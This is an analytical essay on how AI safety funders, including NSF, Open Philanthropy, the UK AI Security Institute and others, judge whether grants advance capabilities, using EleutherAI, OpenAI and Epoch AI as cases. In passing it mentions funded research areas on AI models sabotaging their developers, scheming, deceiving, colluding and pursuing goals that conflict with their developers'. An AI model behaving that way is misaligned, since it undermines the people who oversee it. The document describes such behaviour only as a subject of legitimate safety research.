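An outsider can therefore measure whether a method improved a specific behaviour without improving general ability, if someone has run a controlled comparison. EleutherAI's filtering study and Geodesic's alignment pretraining both meet this condition. Pythia doesn't, because it was built to help other people do research, and testing the models wouldn't show how much it helped.

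### An estimate that includes indirect effects

In 2022, Leahy's interviewer tried to include effects of this kind in an estimate. The unit was the harm done by publishing the GPT-3 paper, and the 80% ranges for eight effects added up to a range of −1 to 3.275.

That total would be a correct 80% range only if the errors in the eight guesses moved together, so that if one effect was near the bottom of its range, the others were too. If the errors are independent, some of them cancel out. The midpoints of the eight ranges add up to 1.14. If the errors are also bell-shaped, squaring half the width of each range, adding the squares and taking the square root gives a margin of 0.84 on either side, so the total is about 0.3 to 2.0.

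| Effects | Ends of the ranges added | Errors treated as independent |
|---|---|---|
| Data, GPT-J, possible later models and interest in scaling | −1.9 to −0.025 | −1.5 to −0.4 |
| Careers, community and interest in alignment | 0.9 to 3.3 | 1.5 to 2.7 |
| All eight | −1 to 3.275 | 0.3 to 2.0 |

Treating the eight guesses as independent looks better for EleutherAI because the whole range is then above zero. But one person made all the guesses, so a general bias towards the group would have affected all of them. Some of the benefits also overlap, because the estimate counts both giving machine learning researchers a place to meet alignment researchers and getting them interested in alignment, and the first is one way of doing the second. A fair range probably lies between the two calculations.

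Either way, the case for EleutherAI on these numbers still rests on people, and its data and models count against it. That conclusion covers only the group's work up to 2022, so it leaves out Pythia and the filtering study, which are more plausibly alignment research than GPT-J is.

### Why the inputs are guesses

The estimates use the harm done by the GPT-3 paper as their unit, but nobody has measured that harm. The individual ranges also have little support. For the Pile, the interviewer noted only that leading AI companies used it to train models. The Pile's harm depends on how soon those companies would have had a substitute, which the estimate doesn't consider.

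The largest possible harm on the list came from models that someone might later release using the same infrastructure. At the worst end of its range, this harm was as bad as that of the GPT-3 paper. An assessor can now partly check this forecast. GPT-NeoX-20B, which was already public when the interviewer wrote, is still the largest model that EleutherAI has trained from scratch. If the item is set at −0.1, the mildest value in its range, the middle estimate for the four effects in the first row of the table improves from about −1 to about −0.5. The four effects would still be harmful on balance, but about half of the estimated harm depends on this one uncertain guess.

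Fairly small mistakes could also change the overall verdict. The midpoints of the benefits add up to 2.1 and those of the harms to 0.96, so the two would cancel out if the interviewer overestimated the benefits by a factor of 2.2.

People who make such estimates often disagree by far more than that, as NunoSempere (2022) found in *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*. ("EA" is effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources.) Six researchers each spent an hour or two comparing the value of 15 pieces of research, from a forum comment to the paper that founded information theory. They broadly agreed on the ranking, but some of their values differed by several orders of magnitude. One researcher valued the best item about 100,000 times as highly as the worst, while for another the ratio was in the trillions.

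The researchers also contradicted themselves. One researcher's step-by-step comparisons implied that one work was 400 times as valuable as another, but a direct comparison by the same researcher put the figure at 33. More time and discussion might have reduced these differences. Still, the works already existed, which should have made them easier to value than a grant proposal. NunoSempere guessed that funders were just as inconsistent. One of the six said they had little intuition for the effect of a piece of research unless they had thought hard about it, because most of the impact depends on a few specific events, such as a report changing one funder's decision.

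### Questions an assessor can answer from evidence

An assessor can look for those specific events without estimating a total. This also helps protect against applicants who describe capabilities work as safety work to attract grants, which *Safetywashing* identifies as one source of the problem.

**Who uses the output?** Useful evidence includes papers that ran the model, software that depends on the code, and projects that trained on the data. Citations and downloads are weaker evidence, because many papers mention a model without using it. The group that produced the output may not know who uses it. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), an interview study, found that people who had built safety benchmarks were often unsure whether anyone used them.

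To find out what researchers use an open model for, an assessor can read a random sample of the papers that use it and record what each one tried to improve or explain. Researchers may fine-tune a model, for example, to make it better at chemistry or to test whether a safeguard survives the fine-tuning. The sample should include work on capabilities, so that the assessor counts harms in the same way as benefits.

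**What would researchers have used instead?** In their study of open models, Miller and colleagues asked whether the researchers behind each paper could have done the same work through a closed model's interface. They counted a paper as needing the weights only if they found a passage describing a use that required them. A second or third reader reviewed difficult cases. An assessor of an open training group would also ask whether another open model or dataset was available at the time, and what researchers would have lost by doing without the group's version.

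Some uses of non-profits' work are well enough documented to show what the answers look like:

| Output | User and purpose | Likely alternative |
|---|---|---|
| A checkpoint from EleutherAI's filtering study | Geodesic, to test alignment pretraining | Paying for most of another training run of about 20,000 chip-hours |
| Ai2's Olmo 3 data | Vetter and colleagues, to look for the origins of misaligned behaviour | Another open dataset, since the makers of their models had published none |
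| The Pile | Microsoft and Nvidia, to train a model with 530 billion weights | Assembling more of the data themselves |
| YaRN | DeepSeek, to let a model handle longer documents | A similar method that needed more training |

Some users won't appear in published papers. Those working on capabilities are probably missing more often than those working on alignment, because a company that trains a product on someone else's data has little reason to say so. An assessor can partly correct for this by asking engineers at those companies, in confidence, what they used and how long it would have taken to build a replacement.

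## What funders' written rules say

Most calls for proposals in AI safety list the topics the funder wants and have no rule about capabilities research. A few exclude work that mainly makes AI perform better, or ask reviewers to look for harmful side effects.

### Safety gained through better performance

In February 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) offered $20 million over two years for research on the safety of systems that use machine learning. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the foundation of Open Philanthropy's main donors, were partners in the programme. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) rules out proposals that "increase safety primarily as a downstream effect of improving standard system performance metrics", such as accuracy on standard tasks.

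The forum post announcing the programme, *USD20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, presents this clause as excluding research with high capabilities externalities. A commenter objected that the wording is narrower and excludes only work that makes a system safer by making it less incompetent. The commenter thought it might still allow work that makes a model more aware of its own situation, or tools more useful for capabilities than for safety.

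The commenter is right. The clause concerns how a project makes a system safer, while a capabilities externality is a side effect of the project. Suppose a team invents a tool that monitors a model's internal activity for signs of deception, and engineers can also use it to halve the cost of training. The safety gain doesn't come from better test scores, so NSF could fund the project despite its large effect on capabilities. Now suppose another team makes a little-used hospital system safer by making its diagnoses slightly more accurate. NSF would exclude that project, although it would hardly speed up AI. The clause is better suited to keeping NSF from paying for improvements that ordinary progress would bring anyway.

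NSF's other rules would have been a bigger obstacle for an open training group. Every applicant had to name a safety property of a complete system, explain why it was critical, and plan how to test it. A group that wanted to train a general-purpose model for others to study would have had no such property to demonstrate. NSF also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries. Read literally, that exclusion would have ruled out much of EleutherAI's filtering study, which measured how well models withstood deliberate tampering.

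### Open Philanthropy's 21 research areas

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), a larger call two years after NSF's, does not repeat NSF's clause. It offered about $40 million over five months for technical AI safety research, with typical grants of $50,000 to $5 million. Of the 21 research areas it lists, it favours eight and advises applicants to avoid three, where the bar is high. One favoured area is control evaluations, which test whether AI systems would succeed in sabotaging their developers if they tried. Open Philanthropy chose areas its evaluators knew and did not claim that they were objectively the most important. It also expected to fund some work outside the list.

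In a separate guide, Open Philanthropy (2025) sets eligibility criteria for most of the areas. Neither the call nor the guide includes a general test of a project's effect on capabilities, but a few criteria serve a similar purpose within one area. For example, applicants who study jailbreaks and unintended misbehaviour must look for cases in which a model competently pursues a goal its developers tried to forbid. With reasoning similar to NSF's, Open Philanthropy excludes cases in which the model is merely confused, because it expects those to disappear as models become more capable.

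More often, the guide treats a loss of capability as a drawback. Open Philanthropy wants alternatives to adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs designed to make it misbehave, partly because that method makes models less capable in general. It would also prefer new ways of aligning superintelligence to have some chance of matching the efficiency of current training. These preferences make developers more likely to adopt the results, but give applicants no reason to avoid making models more capable.

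Open Philanthropy even welcomes a possible gain in capability in one of its favourite areas. It invites researchers to use what they know about a model's internals to draw out its full abilities during testing, so that evaluators don't underestimate it. According to the guide, strong versions of this could work as "capability augmentation", for instance by removing parts of the weights that are only noise. A company could use the same method to improve a product.

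Open Philanthropy ran a separate call on testing what models can do. In *Capability evaluations are not on track*, Coefficient Giving asks for harder tests of abilities relevant to catastrophic risks. Measuring an ability is different from increasing it, so a rule that excluded every proposal about capabilities would block useful safety work. Still, a good test of a dangerous ability can also help a developer improve it.

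### Model training that the call invites

Some of the work Open Philanthropy asked for requires training models. One high-bar area is more transparent architectures, which are new language model designs that are easier for people to understand. In the call, Open Philanthropy asks applicants to aim for at least a "Pythia-level model", specified in the guide as the smallest model in EleutherAI's Pythia family, which has 70 million weights. It set this minimum because a design that helps with a toy network may not help with a language model. It did not set a maximum. Applicants also have to check whether the new model is easier to interpret than existing ones, so training and publishing a model wouldn't be enough.

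Open Philanthropy's stated reasons for the high bar were that it thought the topic had attracted more interest than its chances of success justified, and that its own staff might not be able to recognise the useful proposals, neither of which concerns capabilities.

Another area without a high bar is training models to do more of their reasoning in words. Open Philanthropy wanted models that are weak when they answer immediately but much stronger when they write out their steps, because people can read the steps. One suggested project would alter or filter the pretraining data so that a model couldn't reason about scheming without writing that reasoning down. EleutherAI and Geodesic have run similar experiments. Even the smallest typical grant would cover one of Geodesic's full training runs at the illustrative price of $40,000.

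This area carries more capabilities risk than its place on the list suggests, because companies also want small models that reason well. To address this, Open Philanthropy asked applicants to go beyond what companies already have a commercial reason to do. This condition keeps the funder from paying for work that would happen anyway, but companies can still use the results.

Many of the other suggested projects, such as repeating an experiment on open-weight models or tracing how a behaviour emerges during training, need models that somebody else has already published. The funding for projects on the list is therefore mostly for people who use open models. But Open Philanthropy also offered general support to research non-profits, which could in principle pay for making open models.

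### What Coefficient Giving has published in 2026

In July 2026, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, still had its 2025 call on its website, marked as closed. It does not appear to have issued a newer call for technical safety. *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a page from the MATS training programme for safety researchers, lists possible tasks for fellows who join the funder's technical team, including writing a section of a future call and pitching neglected projects to potential grantees.

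Coefficient Giving's AI governance call closed in January 2026. According to the notice reproduced by Granted AI, a grants database, the funder moved staff from that call to finding and filling important gaps itself. When staff approach groups directly, outsiders can learn less from published criteria about how staff choose which groups to fund.

A newer call, described in Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026), offers $10–30 million from Coefficient Giving for work on how advances in AI affect health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries. It excludes building new AI tools or models, but this exclusion sets the scope of a health programme and doesn't show how the technical team would treat a training run proposed by an alignment researcher.

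### Other funders that choose by topic

The UK AI Security Institute started the Alignment Project in July 2025 with a coalition that includes Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. The institute describes a £15 million fund in *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, but reports that the first round alone awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects.

Under the UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*, a project is in scope if it addresses how to prevent AI systems from taking actions that threaten collective security, even if they try to, or how to design systems that don't try. Geodesic's attempt to give models good dispositions during pretraining fits the second of these problems well.

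The UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply* (2025) gives five criteria: a proposal should be relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and its team and budget should be adequate. None of these concerns capabilities. Applicants must consider "potential risks and mitigation strategies", but this comes under feasibility and probably refers to risks to the project's success. Each member of the coalition may also score proposals by its own criteria, so the published list may not be complete.

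Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder of research, ran a call for proposals in 2026 with grants that could reach $5 million or more. The call's three aims are to understand and forecast misalignment, to develop measurements and interventions that work in new situations, and to oversee AI systems that exceed human abilities or interact with one another. Schmidt Sciences (2026) lists common reasons proposals fail, such as vague methods or a benchmark with no evidence that it measures the right thing, but the list does not include harm from faster AI progress.

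The accompanying agenda, Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), shows how broad a topic can be. It includes the question of how a model's design, training data and size shape what it learns. Work like Pythia could help answer that, but so could research on training better models more cheaply. For this question the agenda cites, among other works, a 2022 paper by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind on getting the best model from a fixed amount of computing. Another question is what evidence would distinguish a real change in a model's goals from better performance in familiar situations. Schmidt Sciences treats this as a research question, whereas NSF made a similar distinction a condition of funding.

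A topic list excludes projects with no evident connection to alignment, but it admits any project on a listed topic, including one that advances capabilities more than safety. It can also wrongly exclude work that supports many topics without belonging to one, such as a well-documented training dataset. Open Philanthropy, the UK AI Security Institute and Schmidt Sciences reduce that risk by considering work outside their lists, which leaves more to their staff's judgement.

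### Threat models

Some funders also ask how a project would reduce a particular danger. Open Philanthropy told applicants that it might ask them to connect their proposals to two scenarios. In the first, companies and governments rely on AI agents with nearly human ability, some of which have developed goals that conflict with those of their developers and users. In the second, AI becomes far more capable than people, and safety methods that depend on AI being unable to outwit people stop working. Schmidt Sciences asks for a plausible argument that a project will meaningfully reduce risks from frontier AI systems.

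Asking for a threat model excludes applicants who have added the word "safety" to an unrelated project and can't explain the connection. It would not have excluded EleutherAI's largest model, since Black and colleagues explained how releasing it might help prevent a catastrophe. A critic could accept that argument and still think the release would do more to speed up AI. A threat model helps a funder judge whether a project could help, but to judge its differential effect, the funder also needs to know how much it would speed up AI.

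A fund with a narrow threat model can also exclude good work on a related danger. EleutherAI's filtering study was mainly about people misusing a model's knowledge of biology, so it might fall outside the scope of the Alignment Project, which is about systems that are themselves misaligned. This is possible even though researchers from the UK AI Security Institute helped carry out the study. Open Philanthropy's list, by contrast, included removing dangerous knowledge, such as virology, from a model.

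### An exclusion for capability advancement

The most explicit rule against capabilities research is in a $10 million funding call from 2026 on the risks of interactions between AI agents that belong to different people or companies. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation involving AI, ran the call with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, Google.org and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency.

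The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Out-of-Scope Topics* excludes work that mainly aims to make agents more capable, individually or together, without a clear safety motivation. A project that mostly improves performance and examines safety only as an afterthought is "out of scope regardless of framing". For example, a project that trained agents to negotiate better deals, then added a chapter on how this might prevent conflict, would not qualify.

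The rule is broader than NSF's because reviewers can consider what a project mainly produces, however it claims to improve safety. So of these calls, it most closely matches the critics' view of open training. But it doesn't cover side effects. A project whose main contribution is a better way to detect collusion between agents would pass, even if the same method also made teams of agents much more productive.

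It could also wrongly block a useful tool. A model trained from scratch may well perform better at a task, and its main value to safety may come later, from other people's experiments. The foundation reduces this risk a little by welcoming research that produces open tools and frameworks.

Two other exclusions in the same call would affect open training groups more. The foundation rules out research on the safety of a single agent, which covers EleutherAI's filtering and Geodesic's pretraining experiments. It also rules out "toy systems", meaning projects that don't engage with agents based on frontier models in realistic conditions. This second exclusion makes the results more relevant, but it discourages work on the small models that pose the least danger.

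The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* adds a test of "philanthropic fit", under which applicants should identify a reason why companies are unlikely to solve the problem themselves. The Alignment Project, by contrast, accepts applications from companies and offers investment to speed up commercial alignment products, according to the UK AI Security Institute. A safety method that companies wanted to buy, as RLHF would have been, might therefore help an application to the Alignment Project and hurt one to the Cooperative AI Foundation.

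### Reviews of side effects

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Assessment Criteria* for its research grants include whether a project might have harmful consequences, "such as contributing to development of more dangerous systems", and whether the applicants are managing that risk properly. Reviewers also consider how likely very similar work is to happen soon without the grant.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Research Grants 2025* (2025) gave high priority to understanding and evaluating abilities relevant to cooperation. In its notes on this area, the foundation warns applicants that many capabilities have both good and bad uses. For example, an agent that is good at predicting what others will do may be better at both cooperating with people and exploiting them. The foundation also invites research on whether it is possible to develop the beneficial capabilities ahead of the rest.

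The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund) says in *Our grantmaking process* that it tries to screen out grants with a high enough probability of doing great harm. It is particularly concerned about work that could make AI progress significantly faster or help developers present dangerous AI as safe.

A side-effect review can catch projects that an exclusion misses, such as a monitoring tool that also makes training much cheaper. But the outcome depends on the reviewers' estimates, so two reviewers who disagreed about acceleration as much as Christiano and Habryka did over ChatGPT could reach opposite decisions on the same application. Neither funder gives a number for how much acceleration is too much, and the Cooperative AI Foundation doesn't explain how it weighs risk against its other four criteria.

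Screening for harm also favours cautious projects over valuable ones. A project with a 10% chance of speeding up AI might still be worth funding if its safety benefits were large and likely, but a reviewer who screens for harm before considering benefits would reject it.

### Conditions on publication

Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company that releases open-weight models, began offering safety grants in August 2026. Each is worth up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its model fine-tuning service. *Announcing Safety Research Grants* gives a deliberately incomplete list of suggested topics. Several bear on open models, including safeguards that survive tampering and better ways to find hazardous training data.

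Thinking Machines Lab's *Safety Research Grants* suggests one experiment that would measure a differential effect directly. Researchers would fine-tune a model to improve skills that help defenders against hackers, then measure how much the training also helped attackers. Other applicants don't have to make such a comparison. The company selects proposals for their relevance to model safety, feasibility, valid measurements, and simple, widely applicable methods.

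The grant terms have more to do with capabilities than the selection criteria do. Thinking Machines Lab's *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026) encourage researchers to publish and require an open licence for anything they publish. Researchers need the company's written approval before publishing work that uses its materials or refers to it. The company receives a permanent right to use the results for any legal purpose, including training and improving its products, and has no duty to keep them confidential.

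An open licence helps other safety researchers check and reuse the work, but it equally helps anyone who wants to use it to build more capable models. A group that followed Conjecture's policy of keeping risky findings secret would have difficulty accepting these terms, because it couldn't share such a finding with the company in confidence. The company could also use the approval rule to hold back a paper that criticised its models, although the terms don't state its grounds for refusing.

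### The calls compared

The table covers conditions that the funders state in their calls and accompanying pages. A dash means that they state none of that kind.

| Call | Topic list | Threat model | Capabilities exclusion | Side-effect review | Publication conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF, 2023 | Safety of systems that use machine learning | A safety property and why it is critical | Safety gained mainly through standard performance | – | A data management plan |
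| Open Philanthropy, 2025 | 21 areas, others possible | Two scenarios, if asked | – | – | – |
| UK AI Security Institute, Alignment Project, 2025 | Priority areas, others possible | Risks from misaligned AI | – | – | A plan for sharing or applying findings |
| Schmidt Sciences, 2026 | Three aims | A plausible argument for reducing frontier risks | – | – | – |
| Cooperative AI Foundation, own grants, 2025 | Listed areas only | Large-scale benefit to society | – | Could it contribute to more dangerous systems? | – |
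| Cooperative AI Foundation, joint call, 2026 | Interacting agents with different owners | Risks from those interactions | Better performance as the main contribution | – | – |
| Thinking Machines Lab, 2026 | Open-ended | Relevance to model safety | – | – | Open licence, company approval in some cases, company may train on results |

Open Philanthropy, the UK AI Security Institute, Schmidt Sciences in its own call, and Thinking Machines Lab therefore state no general capabilities test. Their staff may still consider the question. Open Philanthropy, for instance, planned to discuss its biggest concerns further with applicants for larger grants, and those concerns could well include capabilities. But an applicant can't tell from the published rules how much acceleration such a funder would accept, and an outsider can't check whether the funder treats similar projects alike.

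A project like GPT-J, a general-purpose model trained so that other people could study it, would fare differently under these rules. NSF would probably have rejected it because it had no safety property to test. The joint call would exclude it because its main product is a capable model. Under the foundation's own criteria, it would first have to match a listed area, and reviewers would then have to estimate its effect on AI progress. Open Philanthropy could have considered it as a proposal outside the 21 areas, and had no published rule about capabilities that would count against it.

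Hendrycks and Mazeika recommended measuring a project's effect on general ability as well as on safety, but none of the seven calls requires every applicant to do this. Measuring both would add little work to an experiment with a comparison model, such as EleutherAI's or Geodesic's. For a dataset or a general-purpose model, the applicant would have to predict who will use it, and the funder would need to check that prediction after the grant.

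## How funders have decided real cases

Most published calls for funding proposals have no rule about capabilities research, so individual decisions are better evidence of how funders separate it from alignment work. EleutherAI is the most useful case because two safety funders considered supporting it and reached different decisions.

### EleutherAI's refusal and its later grant

Connor Leahy asked the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) to support EleutherAI. Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, recalled that they declined because the group "sure mostly seemed like capabilities-research", but told Leahy they would be interested in funding alignment research by some of the same people. This account rests on Habryka's recollection, and he doesn't say which projects the application covered or how much harm the managers expected from them.

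The LTFF did pay for alignment work that involved some of EleutherAI's founders. A report on 16 months of the fund's grants, *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), lists $316,000 for SERI MATS, which pairs new alignment researchers with mentors. Leo Gao was one of its early mentors. The fund also gave $72,827 for a workshop run by Leahy and Black's company, Conjecture.

Open Philanthropy later recommended a four-year, $2,642,273 grant to EleutherAI, or about $660,000 a year. The grant was to support research by Nora Belrose, the group's head of interpretability, and let her hire others to help.

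Stella Biderman, EleutherAI's director, said the grant was very easy to get. She and Belrose told the funder about recent projects, including a way to read a model's developing prediction from its intermediate layers. Some people at Open Philanthropy were surprised that they shared interests with EleutherAI. Biderman said the two sides spent about half an hour clarifying the group's research agenda and another half hour discussing what it wanted to do next.

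Biderman's examples also included a paper on sparse autoencoders. A reader questioned whether EleutherAI deserved credit for it, because they had thought people at Apollo Research did most of the work. Biderman replied that the project had moved to EleutherAI's server and that three of the five authors had chosen to list EleutherAI as an affiliation. EleutherAI lets volunteers do this on any work it organises. For a group this loosely organised, a list of papers is a poor guide to what a grant would fund. Naming a researcher and a subject, as Open Philanthropy did, makes that clearer.

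The two decisions are consistent. The LTFF refused to support the group as a whole, and Open Philanthropy funded one researcher's programme within it. Both funders separated the research from the organisation. Asya Bergal, who chaired the LTFF and worked at Open Philanthropy, had warned applicants not to take a refusal from one funder as a sign that the other would refuse. But the funders were not fully independent, since Open Philanthropy supplied about 45% of the LTFF's funding in 2022.

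### Where a restricted grant goes

A restricted grant may not have the effect its terms suggest, because the recipient can move its own money elsewhere. Suppose a group plans to spend $0.6 million of its own money on interpretability, and a funder then gives it $1 million restricted to interpretability. If the group moves its own $0.6 million to model training, the grant has increased interpretability spending by only $0.4 million, although the accounts will correctly show that the group spent the whole grant on interpretability.

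The table repeats the calculation for other plans. The last column gives the ratio of harm from a dollar of training to good from a dollar of interpretability at which the grant does as much harm as good.

| Group's own planned spending on interpretability | Added to interpretability | Freed for training | Break-even ratio of harm to good |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1 million | None | No freed money to do harm |
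| $0.3 million | $0.7 million | $0.3 million | 2.3 |
| $0.6 million | $0.4 million | $0.6 million | 0.67 |
| $1 million | None | $1 million | 0 |

If the group had planned to spend $0.6 million, the grant does net harm if a dollar of training does more than two-thirds as much harm as a dollar of interpretability does good. A funder can ignore this if it thinks the group's training is harmless, but not if it refused general support because the training seemed harmful.

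These figures assume the worst case, in which the group moves all the money it can. If it left its own $0.6 million where it was, interpretability would gain the full $1 million. EleutherAI was probably somewhere in between. It was already doing interpretability research, so part of the grant may have replaced other support. But the grant also paid for new researchers, whom a small non-profit might not have hired otherwise. A funder can check by asking for the group's budget with and without the grant.

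The LTFF's offer to fund individuals had an advantage over a grant to the group. EleutherAI's early volunteers got their computing free, so they were probably shorter of time than of money. Paying one of them to work full-time on alignment would have taken that person away from training models, whereas a group grant might have freed money for more training.

The LTFF's Caleb Parikh raised the same problem when evaluating Conjecture's workshop to bring alignment researchers together with AI researchers in Japan. Organisations with flexible budgets have an incentive to seek grants for their most appealing projects, then spend the money this frees up on less valuable ones. Parikh was also unsure whether the workshop would have happened anyway, and had doubts about giving Conjecture more influence. Because of these three concerns, Parikh modelled the $72,827 grant as about a quarter as cost-effective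 as it would otherwise have been, but didn't consider that discount particularly reliable. The fund made the grant despite the concerns.

Fungibility also affects donations to grantmakers. In 2023 an evaluator of charitable funds considered a fund run by Longview, a grantmaker concerned with global catastrophic risks. The evaluator reviewed Longview's grantmaking in general because it expected donations to that fund to free up money for Longview's other grantmaking.

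### A small model that the LTFF paid for

The LTFF's managers funded at least one project that involved building a model. In May 2022 the fund gave Philipp Bongartz $25,000 to enable prosaic alignment research with a model that handled both chess and ordinary language. The payout report describes the grant in one line and doesn't explain why the managers considered it alignment work.

A list of applications that the fund narrowly turned down gives a better idea of the reasoning. To protect applicants, the managers fictionalised the entries, basing each on one to three real applications. One entry asked for $25,000 to continue research on a chess language model, after an earlier LTFF grant had produced a training dataset and some initial analysis. The applicant wanted to make the model less aggressive and develop ways to get such models to follow high-level priorities. This may well be Bongartz's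 project. The managers presented it as work they would have funded with more money, so concern about capabilities was not the reason they turned it down.

A chess model is of little use to a company building a general assistant, and this one had a particular behaviour for the applicant to study and change. Neither was true of GPT-J. The managers may have considered this difference, but they did not state it as a rule.

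Their longer explanations don't state one either. Bergal and colleagues wrote more than a line about 15 of the 327 grants in the report, but they didn't discuss in any of these explanations whether the project itself might make AI more capable. For example, Thomas Larsen asked whether a $167,480 project on detecting dishonesty in AI systems would help with alignment if it succeeded, and how likely the team was to succeed. Few of the 15 projects carried an obvious capabilities risk, so the managers may have thought about it and found nothing worth writing down. Still, an applicant who wanted to train models could not have learned from these explanations what the fund would accept.

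### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI, then a non-profit, $30 million over three years, almost as much as the LTFF has given to all its grantees since 2017. OpenAI had first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed general support instead. It therefore paid for the whole organisation when it could have paid for the safety work alone, the opposite of what it later did with EleutherAI.

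Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) says the case for the $30 million grant depended on a partnership in which Holden Karnofsky, the funder's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other member. Open Philanthropy wanted to be close to an organisation that was trying to build transformative AI, was advancing the state of the art and employed leading researchers. It thought such organisations would be essential for safety work, and that OpenAI might become extraordinarily important if transformative AI arrived within 20 years. So OpenAI's capabilities research was one of the reasons for the grant. The published reasoning doesn't discuss whether the money might speed up AI.

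Open Philanthropy had doubts about openness. When OpenAI launched, it emphasised distributing AI broadly. Open Philanthropy thought this might reduce risk, but that keeping major breakthroughs secure might also turn out to be important. By 2017 it no longer knew of any clear disagreement with OpenAI, though it expected that some might arise.

Open Philanthropy also disclosed some close personal connections to OpenAI. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisors to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. These connections gave Karnofsky unusually good information about OpenAI but made it harder for the funder to assess the company impartially.

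Hoffman (2017), an early critic, argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that if the money didn't matter much to OpenAI, its main gain from the grant was a safety funder's endorsement. Restricting a grant doesn't avoid this problem, because a group can cite a funder's support when it recruits staff or seeks other donors, whatever the money was for.

OpenAI went on to create a for-profit company, train GPT-3 and release ChatGPT. Commenters on *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* discussed how much of this was due to the grant. One, who had looked through communications from the time and talked to Karnofsky, saw effectively no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without the grant. The commenter thought it more likely that OpenAI would have run short of money sooner and created its for-profit company earlier, or that its other funders would have given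 more.

Another commenter replied that the money might still have bought OpenAI more chances to succeed. The commenter compared this to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing an impressive model. On those invented numbers, 30 draws give a 26% chance of at least one success. But a lab that can already afford 200 draws has an 87% chance without the grant and 90% with it. OpenAI's original backers had pledged up to $1 billion, so if most of that was really available, the grant made little difference. The first commenter, who had sat on the board of another AI lab, answered that investors will back a lab on much smaller signs of progress than this comparison assumes.

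The money therefore probably did less harm than OpenAI's later success might suggest. The benefits are harder to assess. Open Philanthropy had said in advance that it would ask whether the partnership had concretely changed OpenAI's activities, which was a good test. The commenter who had talked to Karnofsky said Karnofsky made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them, but gave no example of a decision he had changed. The commenter noted that influence on a board is hard to establish and was unsure what could legally be made public.

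### Epoch AI and Mechanize

Grants also pay for skills and reputations that people take with them when they leave. In April 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI, announced Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work. Two colleagues, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, joined him. The company planned to build simulated workplaces, tests and training data so that AI systems could learn to do people's jobs. *A tech founder is getting skewered online after announcing his startup aims* (Dyos, 2025) reported that critics called Besiroglu a traitor and saw the news as nearly confirming that Epoch AI's research fed into frontier capabilities.

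Open Philanthropy had been Epoch AI's main funder. In online discussions, one critic thought the funder's grants had very likely supported early work on the start-up by paying the founders' salaries, but had found no evidence that the founders worked on it while at Epoch AI. A defender replied that the funder had wanted good reports and data, and had received them. Both could be right, because a grant can produce the research it paid for while the staff it funds learn things they later use to advance capabilities.

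The founders may have advanced capabilities since then. One supporter of the company thinks it mostly sells coding environments to Anthropic, which can use them to train models by reinforcement learning. At EleutherAI, several leaders had moved the other way, taking what they learned from building models into alignment work. A funder can't control either kind of move by restricting what a grant may pay for.

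Another question was whether a group should return money if its views change after fundraising. In early 2023 Epoch AI was seeking funds to last until September 2025. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, said he had helped start it partly to learn about AI risk and had become more sceptical of that risk as he learned more. One commenter asked whether donors would have funded Epoch so far ahead if they had known this. Sevilla answered that his staff held a range of views and that people worried about AI risk still relied on Epoch's work.

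Epoch AI says in *Our funding* that it is neutral on whether AI progress is good. It acknowledges that many of its projects may advance the state of the art, but says it chooses them to improve public understanding.

Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) kept funding Epoch AI despite the dispute. It had given about $13.3 million before April 2025 and gave another $8.5 million that month. In 2026 it has given about $26 million more, including $22.7 million for general support in October. It seems to consider Epoch's information valuable enough to justify some help to capabilities, though the list of grants doesn't include its reasons.

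### Public money for the Allen Institute's models

In 2025 the US National Science Foundation put about $75 million into Ai2's open models to advance science and American leadership, and Nvidia gave a similar amount. The foundation's share alone was about 28 times Open Philanthropy's grant to EleutherAI. When governments and companies spend this much on open models, a safety funder that refuses to support them has little effect on how many exist. Safety funders also have less need to pay for open models, since alignment researchers such as Vetter and colleagues can use what Ai2 has already published.

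### What funders know about their mistakes

In the 2023 discussion with a potential donor, LTFF manager Linchuan Zhang admitted that the fund had not tracked its harmful grants well. Zhang could not name its ten worst grants or estimate the harm each had done, but said the managers were working on it. Zhang guessed that the fund was more careful about capabilities than most large funders with similar aims, but nobody could check this without such records.

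In another public exchange, a manager agreed that the fund should publish more evaluations of past grants. The fund had commissioned some work on this but was unhappy with the results. The manager wanted future evaluations to cover technical safety research by area, which might have shown whether some kinds of alignment work tended to advance capabilities.

The fund had very little staff time for this. In Zhang (2023), *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, a manager said the fund made about 250 grants a year with the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff, or 2,700 hours if a full-time employee works 1,800 hours a year. At the fund's recent acceptance rate of 37%, 250 grants implies about 670 applications, which leaves about four hours for each even if the managers did nothing else. Open Philanthropy made larger grants but had only one person working full-time on technical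 AI safety grants. Neither funder could have traced what engineers and researchers did with every dataset or model it was asked to support.

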